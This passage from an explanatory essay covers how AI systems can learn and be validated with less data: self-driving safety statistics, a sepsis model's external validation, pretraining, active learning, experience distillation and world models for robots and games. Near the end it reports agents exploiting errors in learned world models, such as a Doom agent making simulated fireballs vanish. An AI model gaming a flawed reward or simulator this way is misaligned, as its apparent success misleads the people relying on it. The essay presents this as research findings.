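The rule of three applies to one fixed system, but companies keep changing their software. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because splitting them would leave too few for each. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, a version that ran for one month would cover about 17 million miles. If nobody died, this would show only that the version's death rate was below about 16 times the national human rate. At Waymo's usual rate, there would be about 11 injury crashes in the same month, so the company would probably notice if an update doubled that number.

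Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence of safety when most of the system is unchanged. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that RAND's approach ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Its alternative is to calculate how much new driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose an update has either left a fleet's death rate at a fifth of the human rate or raised it to twice the human rate. If engineers are 90% sure that the rate is still low, 100 million miles without a death make them 98% sure. If they start at 50%, the same miles bring them only to 88%. Much of the argument is therefore about whether the initial confidence was justified.

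A good overall record can also hide a specific fault. Humanoid Liability describes a software recall in December 2025 after Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. Such encounters are a small part of city driving, so the fault might hardly affect the average crash rate until a car hit a child.

Safety evidence from one city is also weaker in a new one, because driving conditions differ (distribution shift). Waymo left Atlanta out of an earlier comparison because its cars had driven too little there. By June 2026 they had driven 8.6 million miles in the city without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have averaged 1.9 such crashes over that distance and would have had none about 15% of the time, so Waymo's record was not yet clear evidence that its cars have fewer of them. The difference in injury crashes overall was already clear, with about seven for Waymo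 and 56 expected for human drivers.

Medical systems can do much worse at a new site. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sells a model that warns of sepsis. In Epic's tests, the model ranked a random patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that it did so 63% of the time across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Guessing would give 50%. At the alert level studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, while raising alarms for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

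Some of the drop may come from different definitions of sepsis, but a hospital that relied on the original figures would have expected the alarm to perform far better than it did. The hospital could have discovered this fairly easily by testing the alarm on past records, so that no patient had to depend on it untested. About 340 sepsis cases are enough to estimate the share the model misses to within five percentage points, and at Michigan's rate, about 5,100 stays would include that many cases.

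### Testing rare situations on purpose

Developers can save miles by staging rare situations instead of waiting for them. A car's crash rate is the sum, over all the situations it meets, of

how often the situation occurs per mile × chance of crashing when it does

Suppose a child runs into the road once every 100,000 miles, and a company must show that its car hits the child in fewer than one in 1,000 such encounters. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000 encounters without a collision. That would take 300 million miles on ordinary roads, but the company can stage the encounters with dummies on a test track or run them in a simulator.

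Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which Waymo's road miles can't yet provide. But the crashes came from human mistakes, and a machine may make different ones. Someone also has to think of a situation, such as meeting a stopped school bus, before testing it, and then estimate how often it occurs and reproduce it realistically.

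Another shortcut is to count near misses, which happen much more often than crashes. Tesla's *Article 39* reports 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking events with supervised self-driving than in manually driven Teslas. This is a good sign, but the link between these events and deaths is uncertain. The software might brake earlier in ordinary traffic and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry. Here too, a person was watching the road, so the figures don't measure the software alone.

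### Why a person needs only a short test

By the same statistics, a human driving test is weak evidence of safety. If a learner drives 15 miles without a serious mistake, the rule of three shows only that such mistakes happen less than once every five miles, and nobody would license a machine on that evidence alone.

Examiners can accept a short driving test from a person because they know a lot about how people generalise. A learner who stops for a pedestrian at one crossing almost certainly understands that pedestrians matter on streets and in weather that the test didn't cover. The learner also knows that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it, and wants to stay alive. Millions of earlier drivers passed similar tests, and their crash records show roughly what to expect from the next one. The test mainly checks that this learner can control a car and knows the rules.

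A machine's success in one situation is weaker evidence than a person's about how it will do in another, because the machine may have learned a shortcut. A self-driving car might stop for pedestrians at marked crossings but miss one pushing a bicycle across a dark road. If so, every car with that software has the same fault, while a human driver's bad habit affects only the car they drive.

People don't generalise perfectly either. An examiner can't tell whether a careful 17-year-old will later drive drunk, and society accepts many deaths from drivers who passed the test. But the size of that risk is familiar. Regulators could become similarly familiar with the risk from machines by tracking how well earlier results predict performance with new software and in new places. Waymo's injury crash rates were 65% to 90% below the human baseline in all five cities it analysed. That is a good reason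 to expect a rate below the baseline in a similar sixth city, but a much weaker reason to expect one in Minneapolis in January, because none of the five gets much snow.

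## Pretraining on unlabelled data and adapting from few examples

Better learning methods can greatly reduce the number of labels and trials needed to train a self-driving car, though they can do little to reduce the number of miles needed to show that it is safe. The most successful approach so far is to learn general patterns from unlabelled data, then adapt to each task with a few examples.

### How prediction replaces labels

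Self-supervised learning can replace many labels because it takes its training targets from the raw data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* that before pretraining was common, a translation system needed about 40 million pairs of English and French sentences. Modern language models learn much of their translation from ordinary web text, which includes bilingual pages and foreign phrases followed by their meanings.

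A common method for images is contrastive learning. The program takes two crops of the same photo and changes their colours at random. The network turns each crop into a list of numbers, called a representation. Training makes the lists for two crops of one photo more alike, and the lists for different photos less alike. To match partial views of the same photo, the network has to detect shapes, textures and edges. Photos of bruised apples therefore tend to get similar lists, even though none of them were labelled as bruised.

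A few labels can then name whole groups of photos. In the earlier bound, choosing among 2^1000 possible rules took about 70,000 labels at 1% error. If the representation leaves only 1,000 plausible ways to divide the apples, the bound falls to

(ln 1,000 + ln 20) / 0.01 ≈ 990 labels

Pretraining on unlabelled data helps only if one of the rules it leaves to choose from is right. Training with random colour changes makes a network ignore colour, which is useful for recognising dogs but could remove the information that distinguishes a ripe apple from an unripe one. Someone still has to choose a prediction task that suits the job.

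### How many labels pretraining saves

In *Big Self-Supervised Models Are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) measured how much pretraining reduces the need for labels on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photos. They pretrained a network on all the photos without labels, then trained it further with 1%, 10% or all of the labels. The table compares it with the same kind of network trained only on the labelled photos.

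| Labelled photos | Accuracy without pretraining | Accuracy with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 (about 13 of each kind of object) | 25.4% | 57.9% |
| 128,000 | 56.4% | 68.4% |
| 1.28 million | 76.6% | 76.3% |

A model pretrained on the photos without their labels did slightly better with 13,000 labels than a model without pretraining did with 128,000. The benefit disappeared when every photo was labelled, because pretraining used the same photos and added no new ones. A hospital with a million unlabelled scans and a few hundred diagnoses resembles the 13,000-label case, because most of its images have no labels.

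In *Robust and Data-Efficient Generalization of Self-Supervised Machine Learning for Diagnostic Imaging*, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2023) pretrained models on unlabelled medical images and then adapted them to new clinical settings. Their models needed between 1% and 33% of the labels from a new setting to match standard models that had used all of them. The standard models had already been pretrained on labelled everyday photos, so the reduction was beyond what that ordinary form of pretraining provides. But the range is so wide that a hospital would have to run its own test before it could budget for labels.

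### Choosing which examples to label

A developer can get by with even fewer labels by choosing which examples to label, which is called active learning. The usual method is to train a model on a few labelled examples, then request labels for the unlabelled ones it is least sure about, since those labels provide the most information.

The saving is largest for rare classes. Finding 1,000 examples of the rare apple mould by labelling random photos would take a million labels and cost $28,000 at the packing house's rate. If one in 20 of the photos that an early model flags as suspicious shows the mould, the worker needs to label only about 20,000 photos, for about $560.

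Labelling the most uncertain examples can also work less well than labelling random ones. Some apples are so close to the boundary that inspectors disagree about them, and the model's predictions for them will stay uncertain however many it trains on. An early model may also classify one kind of mould as a natural marking with high confidence. The method then won't select photos of that mould, so the worker should label some random photos too. The developer needs a separate random sample to measure the error rate, because a sample full of difficult apples would make the model look worse than it is.

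With very few labels, typical examples are a better choice than uncertain ones. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, grouped photos by their pretrained representations and labelled a typical photo from each group. With ten labels on CIFAR-10, one for each group, a model that also learned from the unlabelled photos reached 93.2% accuracy. Ten random photos, which on average miss three or four of the ten kinds of object, did far worse. With many labels, unusual examples are the better choice, because the model has already learned the typical cases.

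### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning can work with just a few examples. If a packing house describes five apples in a prompt, along with the grade its inspectors gave each one, the model may be able to grade a sixth by the same standard. Pretraining produces this ability as a by-product. Documents differ in language, subject and style, and a model that infers these from the start of a document can better predict the rest.

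But the model keeps nothing once the examples leave the prompt, so it has to process them again each time it does the task. In the experiments described below, a model's record of its attempts at one task was typically more than 80,000 tokens long. If a company used an 80,000-token record 1,000 times a day, the model would have to process 80 million tokens of past attempts every day, unless the company could store and reuse some of the calculation.

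### Training experience into the weights

One remedy is to train the model on its record so that it no longer needs to read the record. This works badly if the model only learns to copy its past actions, because most of them were mistakes or dead ends.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called experience distillation that avoids this. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher reads a cleaned-up record of all the attempts at a task, then goes back through the attempts and decides what it would do at each point. The student learns to make the same decisions without the record.

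Suppose that in a text adventure game, the model wandered around for an hour before it found a lamp in the cellar. The teacher has read how the attempt ended, so at the first step it goes straight to the cellar. Training then makes the student more likely to do this too, by minimising

−Σ log π_θ(a′_t | h_t), summed over the steps t

Here h_t is the recording up to step t, a′_t is the teacher's decision at that point, and π_θ is the student's policy. The recording continues with the original action instead of the teacher's decision, so the method needs no further trials and no world model to predict what that decision would have led to.

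The researchers tested this on 749 programming tasks and six text games. The model first attempted each task several times and could read its earlier attempts.

| Method | Programming tasks solved | Average score on text games |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Original model, with the record in its prompt | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Training to copy the record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
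| Experience distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17.7% (PPO) | 29.9 (GRPO) |

Experience distillation kept 65% of the gain from the record on the programming tasks and 93% on the games. It used 9.6 times fewer attempts than PPO and 57 times fewer than GRPO. These ratios somewhat overstate the savings, because Gou and colleagues counted every attempt in each RL run, including any made after the model reached its best score.

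A more important limitation is that these scores come from the same tasks the model had practised. For the programming tasks, the researchers kept records that ended in a successful repair, so the student may have partly memorised solutions. RL had the same opportunity to memorise and did much worse, so the comparison is still useful evidence of how quickly each method learns a particular task, but it is weaker evidence of how well a model would handle a new one.

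The method could be most useful where attempts are slow or expensive. Gou and colleagues give the examples of making and measuring a new battery material, or having a lawyer review an analysis. The teacher has to reason through every recorded step, so the method uses more computation per attempt to reduce the number needed.

### Learning from written feedback

The record of a failed attempt is more informative than a reward of zero because it shows what went wrong. *GEPA* (2025) uses such records to improve a model's instructions without changing its weights. The model attempts a few problems, then a language model reads the attempts and any error messages, explains what went wrong and rewrites the instructions. The program tests the new instructions and keeps a varied set of the best versions to build on.

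For example, an invoice-matching model might fail on three foreign invoices because it compared amounts before converting the currency. Adding one sentence instructing the model to convert first could fix all three failures and thousands of future ones. GRPO would need many attempts to isolate the step that caused the failures.

Across six tasks, *GEPA* reports results that are on average 6% and at most 20% better than GRPO's, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. GRPO used 24,000 attempts in one comparison, and 35 times fewer would be about 690.

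Instructions are easy to read, correct and move to another model, but they can only draw on abilities the model already has. A paragraph of advice can remind a model to convert currencies, but is unlikely to teach it a language it has barely seen. The explanation can also attribute a failure to the wrong step, so the program has to test each revision. Experience distillation can store far more detail because it changes the weights, but the result is harder to inspect.

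### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

All these methods start from a pretrained model, and pretraining uses enormous amounts of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. They therefore asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation.

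They used only 200 million tokens, about as many as a person hears and reads by adulthood. The standard approach is to train a larger model and go through the text more times. Both helped at first, until the models began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update and so discourages complicated rules. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it, larger models kept improving. This supports the idea that large networks can learn more from the same data, but shows they need different training to do so.

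An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, worked even better. Each model starts from different random weights and sees the text in a different order, so the models learn somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-weight models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run because every model has to process every prompt. Kim and colleagues avoided this by having an ensemble of eight models generate text, then training a single small model on that text and the original text. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best ordinary model of the same size.

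The approach also saved data when a pretrained model was learning mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Part of this saving came from more careful training. Smaller batches alone raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't get the same improvement.

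A model normally learns from one document at a time during pretraining, so it may not learn how a research paper relates to the code that implements it. To capture such relationships, Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents, trained a model to write the second when given the first, and used it to write new documents. Given a review of coffee houses in San Diego, the model produced an essay on espresso machines. They then trained a new model on the real and synthetic text together.

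In the smaller experiment, the new model answered 50.0% of test questions correctly on average, compared with 47.7% for a model that repeated the real text 20 times and 53.2% for one with 20 times as much real text. All three processed 200 billion tokens in their final training run, but that figure excludes training the writing model and generating the documents. If training the writing model took another full run, the total would roughly double.

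Synthetic text also introduces errors. In this experiment, automated checks found factual errors in 15% of the synthetic documents, compared with 2% of real ones. In a larger experiment with 50 billion tokens of real text, the synthetic text's error rate fell to 9%, and the method achieved 48% of the benefit of having much more real text. It still beat the model that had the extra text on two of the six question sets, but such small differences are probably partly noise.

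In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on data that contains no language. They filled a 12 × 12 grid with random symbols and repeatedly updated each cell according to its neighbours, using a rule defined by a small random neural network. Each sequence of grids had a different rule, so the model had to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one, which gave it practice at in-context learning.

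After 164 million tokens of this, the model was trained on ordinary text. It reached a given level of prediction performance sooner than a model trained only on text, and sooner than one that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of other text. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. The model had apparently learned a general way to use context. This is a small example of how a prior can come from data unrelated to the task.

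The benefit for reasoning was less clear. The share of school mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, with four attempts each, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

| Method | Real text | Gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large model with strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | As good as 2.1 times as much text | A model with 1.4 billion weights and about eight passes through the text |
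| Five such models (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | As good as 3.75 times as much text | Five models to train and run |
| Synthetic documents (Yang and colleagues) | 10 billion tokens | 42% of the benefit of 20 times as much text | Training a writing model and generating 75 billion tokens |
| Cellular automata first (Lee and colleagues) | 98 billion tokens | Same prediction quality from about 1.6 times less text | 0.2% more training tokens |

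Kim and colleagues estimate that using an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would help as much as having 5.17 times as much text. That would be a substantial gain for a developer who is running out of data, but it is tiny compared with the roughly 100,000-fold difference between the text a frontier model is trained on and the words a person takes in. The experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs, so the gains at that scale could be larger or smaller.

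### Better learning or better data

In June 2026, Dwarkesh argued that recent progress had come mainly from more and better data, with little improvement in sample efficiency. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, seemed to take the opposite view, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities.

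But Kaplan's claim is about computation. His colleague Sam McCandlish explained that better training methods let a model become more capable with the same amount of computation or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). This compute efficiency can improve while sample efficiency stays the same. For example, many models now use only part of their network for each token, which reduces the computation per token but not the number of tokens the model needs.

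*Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. How much training text that allows depends on the number of weights in use, so Dwarkesh and Kaplan could both be right. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each weight in use. At that rate, 10²⁶ calculations are enough for about 17 trillion tokens with a trillion weights in use, or 170 trillion tokens with 100 billion.

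In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the contributions of better data and better model designs. They took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7.

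These are also compute savings, but they allow a rough estimate of the savings in data. If a developer splits a compute saving equally between a smaller model and less text, the amount of text falls by a factor equal to the square root of the total saving. Better designs would then reduce the text needed by a factor of about 1.9 over six years, and better data would reduce it by a factor of about 3.5. This supports Dwarkesh's view that the learning methods themselves have become only modestly more sample-efficient.

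Even the saving from better data depends on whether one counts the text discarded to produce it. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from pages recommended by Reddit users. Later collections started from scrapes of the whole web, and their creators trained a classifier to predict which pages would most improve a model. A model can learn from fewer tokens of this text, but only because someone collected far more and discarded most of it. Albert Gu, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests in *More learning, less data* that developers put so much work into preparing data because their models learn inefficiently.

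The results may also be different for large models. The largest runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ calculations, ten million times fewer than Anthropic's figure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help little in small models and much more in large ones, so small experiments can underestimate them. Filtering may instead matter less at large scale. Patel and Han suggest that a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well, and that keeping only the best pages can force a developer to repeat them dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, more mixed collection.

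Pretraining also accounts for only part of recent progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining but had overall capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan could reasonably call this a better algorithm. Dwarkesh describes it as a way to make data, in which a model uses computation to make many attempts, a program picks out the good ones, and the model learns to reproduce them. Either way, a developer can turn computation into training data wherever attempts are easy to run in large numbers and a program can check them. Robot attempts are hard to run in large numbers unless most of them take place in simulation.

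## Practising in simulators and learned world models

A simulator is a program that takes the current situation and an action and calculates what happens next. A robot arm practising in one can drop a million apples without damaging any real ones. Engineers can write the simulator's rules by hand, or a network can learn them from recordings. Either way, practice only helps if what works in the simulator also works in the real world.

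### Simulators that people write

Most robot simulators calculate movement from the laws of mechanics. Engineers enter the shape, weight and friction of each part, and some of these numbers are always slightly wrong. If a simulated gripper has more friction than the real one, a policy can learn to hold apples so lightly that the real arm drops them.

Domain randomisation makes a policy less sensitive to such mistakes. Before each attempt, the simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, weight and lighting, so the policy has to learn movements that work across all of them. If the real arm's properties lie within the simulated range, the policy will probably work there too. A wider range takes more practice and can make the policy overcautious, because it has to grip every apple firmly enough to hold the slipperiest one.

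In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand entirely in simulation. The program widened the range of each simulated property whenever the network performed well enough on the current range. A conventional algorithm decided which faces to turn, so the network only had to learn the finger movements. After about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the real hand solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. It could also keep working with a rubber glove on or two fingers tied together, which it had never practised.

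A little real data can make a simulator much more useful. *Champion-level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that practised for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The researchers then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used the data to correct the simulator's errors, and trained the policy a little longer. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Drone racing is a favourable case for simulation, though, because the drone doesn't touch other objects unless it crashes.

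### Learning a simulator from experience

Writing a simulator for every kitchen or packing house would take a great deal of work. A system can instead learn a world model from its own experience. For the sorting arm, the process would be:

1. The arm makes 500 real attempts and records what the camera saw, how the arm moved and what reward it earned.
2. A network learns to predict the next situation and the reward from the current situation and the arm's movement.
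3. The policy practises inside this model. It starts from a recorded situation and chooses a movement, the model predicts the result, and the policy chooses again.
4. The real arm tries out the improved policy.
5. The training program adds the new recordings to the old ones, corrects the model, and repeats the process.

The saving comes mainly from the second step. If each attempt contains 200 movements, it provides 200 examples of how the arm and the apples move, even if it earns no reward. Five hundred attempts therefore provide 100,000 examples, and nobody has to label them.

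A system can also use the model to plan instead of practising in advance. Before each real action, it uses the model to compare several options and takes the one it predicts will turn out best.

### Two hours of Atari

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that plans in this way. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers. Another predicts how this list will change after each action and what reward will follow. A third picks out promising actions, and a fourth estimates the total reward still to come. Before each move in an Atari game, the system simulates 16 continuations, most of them following the actions that look best.

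Training only makes the predicted list resemble the list computed from the real next screen, so the system never has to draw that screen. The system also reviews old games with its latest model and works out what it would do now, so even early, clumsy games remain useful.

Wang and colleagues tested it on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which the agent gets only 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. The usual measure is

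(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so 0 matches random play and 1 matches a person. The human scores come from professional players, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). They got to know each game under the same limit as the agents, as *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29.

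### What the averages hide

EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 games and fell short in 11. The last column of the table is derived from the published scores.

| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
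| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Breakout and Demon Attack account for 38% of the total score across all 26 games. (The individual scores give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, slightly different from the published averages, but the pattern is the same.) The set of games also favours machines because it leaves out those that need advanced exploration or memory, as Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) point out in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*.

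The clearest failure is in the game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. Random movement almost never gets it there. This is the same problem as the 20-press lock, and a world model doesn't solve it, because the model can't learn to predict a reward that the agent has never received. DyMoDreamer made its agent's choices in Freeway much less random, so that it would stop wandering back and forth. Some older systems also scored above 20, so machines can score in this game, but a good world model alone wasn't enough.

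Later results on the same test haven't clearly improved on EfficientZero V2. DyMoDreamer reached a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a mean of 1.10 for a single model that plays all the games, with about 3.5 hours of training per game. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports 0.93.

Feigenbaum and colleagues improved BBF, an agent that does not plan with a world model, by averaging the estimates of five copies of it. This raised its interquartile mean score from 0.84 to 0.96. The interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a few easy games can't dominate it. EfficientZero V2's published scores give about 1.26 on this measure, but the comparison is rough because that figure uses one average per game instead of separate runs.

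### Diamonds in Minecraft

Atari games are simple enough for a small model to predict. Minecraft is much harder, because each game takes place in a new three-dimensional world that the player can dig up and rebuild. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make progressively better tools and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

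*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first system to get diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human examples or a series of easier tasks. It learned a world model while it played and trained its policy on play simulated by that model. Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or roughly 1,400 hours of play.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. A network first learned to predict the video. It then learned to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, using a log of events in each recording. The policy then practised inside the world model by reinforcement learning.

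In the real game, Dreamer 4 got a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long attempts. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of attempts, while a pretrained model that copied the same recordings made one in 11%. An earlier system, VPT, had also got diamonds with mouse and keyboard, but it used 270,000 hours of web video and then 194,000 hours of play. Dreamer 4 is a large advance in learning from recordings, but it still plays very unreliably.

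The experiment on action labels may matter more for robots, because plenty of video shows people doing things but hardly any of it records their exact movements as data. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all 2,541 hours of video while hiding most of the actions, and used two measures of how closely its predictions matched the real video. With actions for only 100 hours, the model gained 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure and 100% on the other. With ten hours, it gained 53% and 75%.

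The model also applied what it had learned about actions to new surroundings. In another test, it received actions only for the ordinary Minecraft world. The game's two other regions look very different, and it saw them only in unlabelled video. It still gained 76% and 80% of the benefit there.

### Planning for a real robot

Meta's V-JEPA 2 applies the same division of labour to real video. It uses the joint-embedding predictive architecture that LeCun proposed in his 2022 position paper. The program hides parts of a video, and the network predicts a representation of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. It can therefore learn where a thrown ball will go without predicting every blade of grass behind it.

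In simplified form, training minimises

| P(E(x)) − Ē(y) |

Here x is the video with parts hidden and y is the complete video. E is the encoder, which turns video into lists of numbers, and P is the predictor, which fills in the missing lists. If E and Ē were the same network, training could reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same list. To prevent this, Ē is a slowly updated copy of E that training doesn't adjust directly.

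In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The recordings had no rewards or task descriptions, but they included the gripper's position, from which the researchers calculated each movement.

The finished system receives a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of 800 possible movements, focuses on those that bring the scene closest to the goal, and repeats this search ten times. The arm makes the best movement, then the system takes a new picture and plans again. The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, and it had no practice there before the tests. Each percentage below comes from 20 attempts.

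| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo, which copies demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

With so few attempts, an 80% success rate is consistent with a true rate from 56% to 94%. The researchers also helped the arm by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages for the last two tasks, and by trying several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked well. Still, 62 hours is very little robot data for a system that works in an unfamiliar room.

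### World models that keep adapting

Much of the follow-up work in 2026 reused V-JEPA 2's encoder without its planner. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) feeds the encoder's output into a policy that also takes instructions in words. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) does something similar with V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version that represents the layout of a scene in more detail.

*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) found that joint-embedding world models can fail to capture velocity. A still picture of a rolling apple shows where it is but not how fast it is moving, so a robot arm that plans from the picture alone may close its gripper too late. The researchers confirmed the problem in officially released models and fixed it by representing position and motion separately, which also improved planning.

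Another weakness is that most world models stop learning when training ends. A robot may then encounter different lighting, an unfamiliar room or an object that weighs less than expected (NYU CDS, *The CDS Monthly Research Feature*, 2026). If the model's predictions are wrong in these conditions, every plan based on them may fail in the same way.

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) lets the model correct itself during the task. After the robot makes the first few movements of its plan, the program compares the result with the model's prediction, adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error, and plans again. Even one adjustment per plan substantially improved success on a range of goal-reaching tasks, without new demonstrations. However, the correction comes only after a mistaken prediction, so it would help more when the robot can still recover, as when an apple rolls away,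 than when it can't, as when a glass has already hit the floor.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a world model for driving, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Auganix's *Waymo Launches Generative 3D World Model to Train Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that Waymo's model produces matching data for cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so the driving software receives the same kinds of input as on a real road.

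The model is mainly useful for rare situations. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that traditional simulators are "constrained by the on-road data they collect", while the new one can create situations that the company's cars have never encountered. Genie 3 had already learned from a huge and varied set of videos, so Waymo can simulate an elephant in the road or a tornado (The Decoder, *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*). The model can also continue a real recording in a new way. In one of Waymo's demonstrations, a recording of a real encounter with a car going the wrong way continues as a generated scene in which Waymo's software takes evasive action.

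A simulation can look realistic without behaving realistically. Waymo can check simulated traffic against millions of miles of recordings, but it has no comparable recordings of elephants. Simulated practice is easiest to check in common situations, where it is least needed. In rare situations, it is more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. If the software fails to brake for a simulated elephant, engineers can investigate why, but software that brakes correctly in the simulation may still fail to do so on a real road.

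Waymo's software had already driven billions of virtual miles before the company built a world model with Genie 3, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026). A lack of simulated practice therefore can't fully explain why its cars still can't drive everywhere people can.

### Policies that exploit mistakes

A policy trained in a world model learns whatever earns reward there, including tricks that depend on the model's mistakes. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned version of the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. In the most predictable version of the model, it survived for nearly all of the 2,100 steps allowed. In the real game it lasted 193 steps, slightly fewer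 than an agent that moved at random.

More randomness in the model's predictions made such tricks less reliable. The best agent trained this way survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

A more thorough search can make the problem worse. Suppose several plans are equally good, but the model's estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The planner will pick the plan that the model overestimates most. On average, that plan will seem about 1.5 points better than it is if the planner compares ten plans, and about 3.2 points better if it compares 1,000.

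Developers limit this in several ways. Dreamer 4's training penalises the policy for straying too far from what the recorded players did, which keeps it in situations covered by the model's training data. EfficientZero V2 relies mainly on real rewards early in training, while its model is still poor. But these precautions don't always work. In *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2025), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that adding imagined experience helped on one standard set of simulated robot tasks but worsened performance on most tasks in another, even though both used the same physics software.

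### Errors that grow

Even without such tricks, small mistakes add up, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose the model misplaces an apple by 1 mm at each step and every existing error grows by 10% per step. After t steps, the total error is

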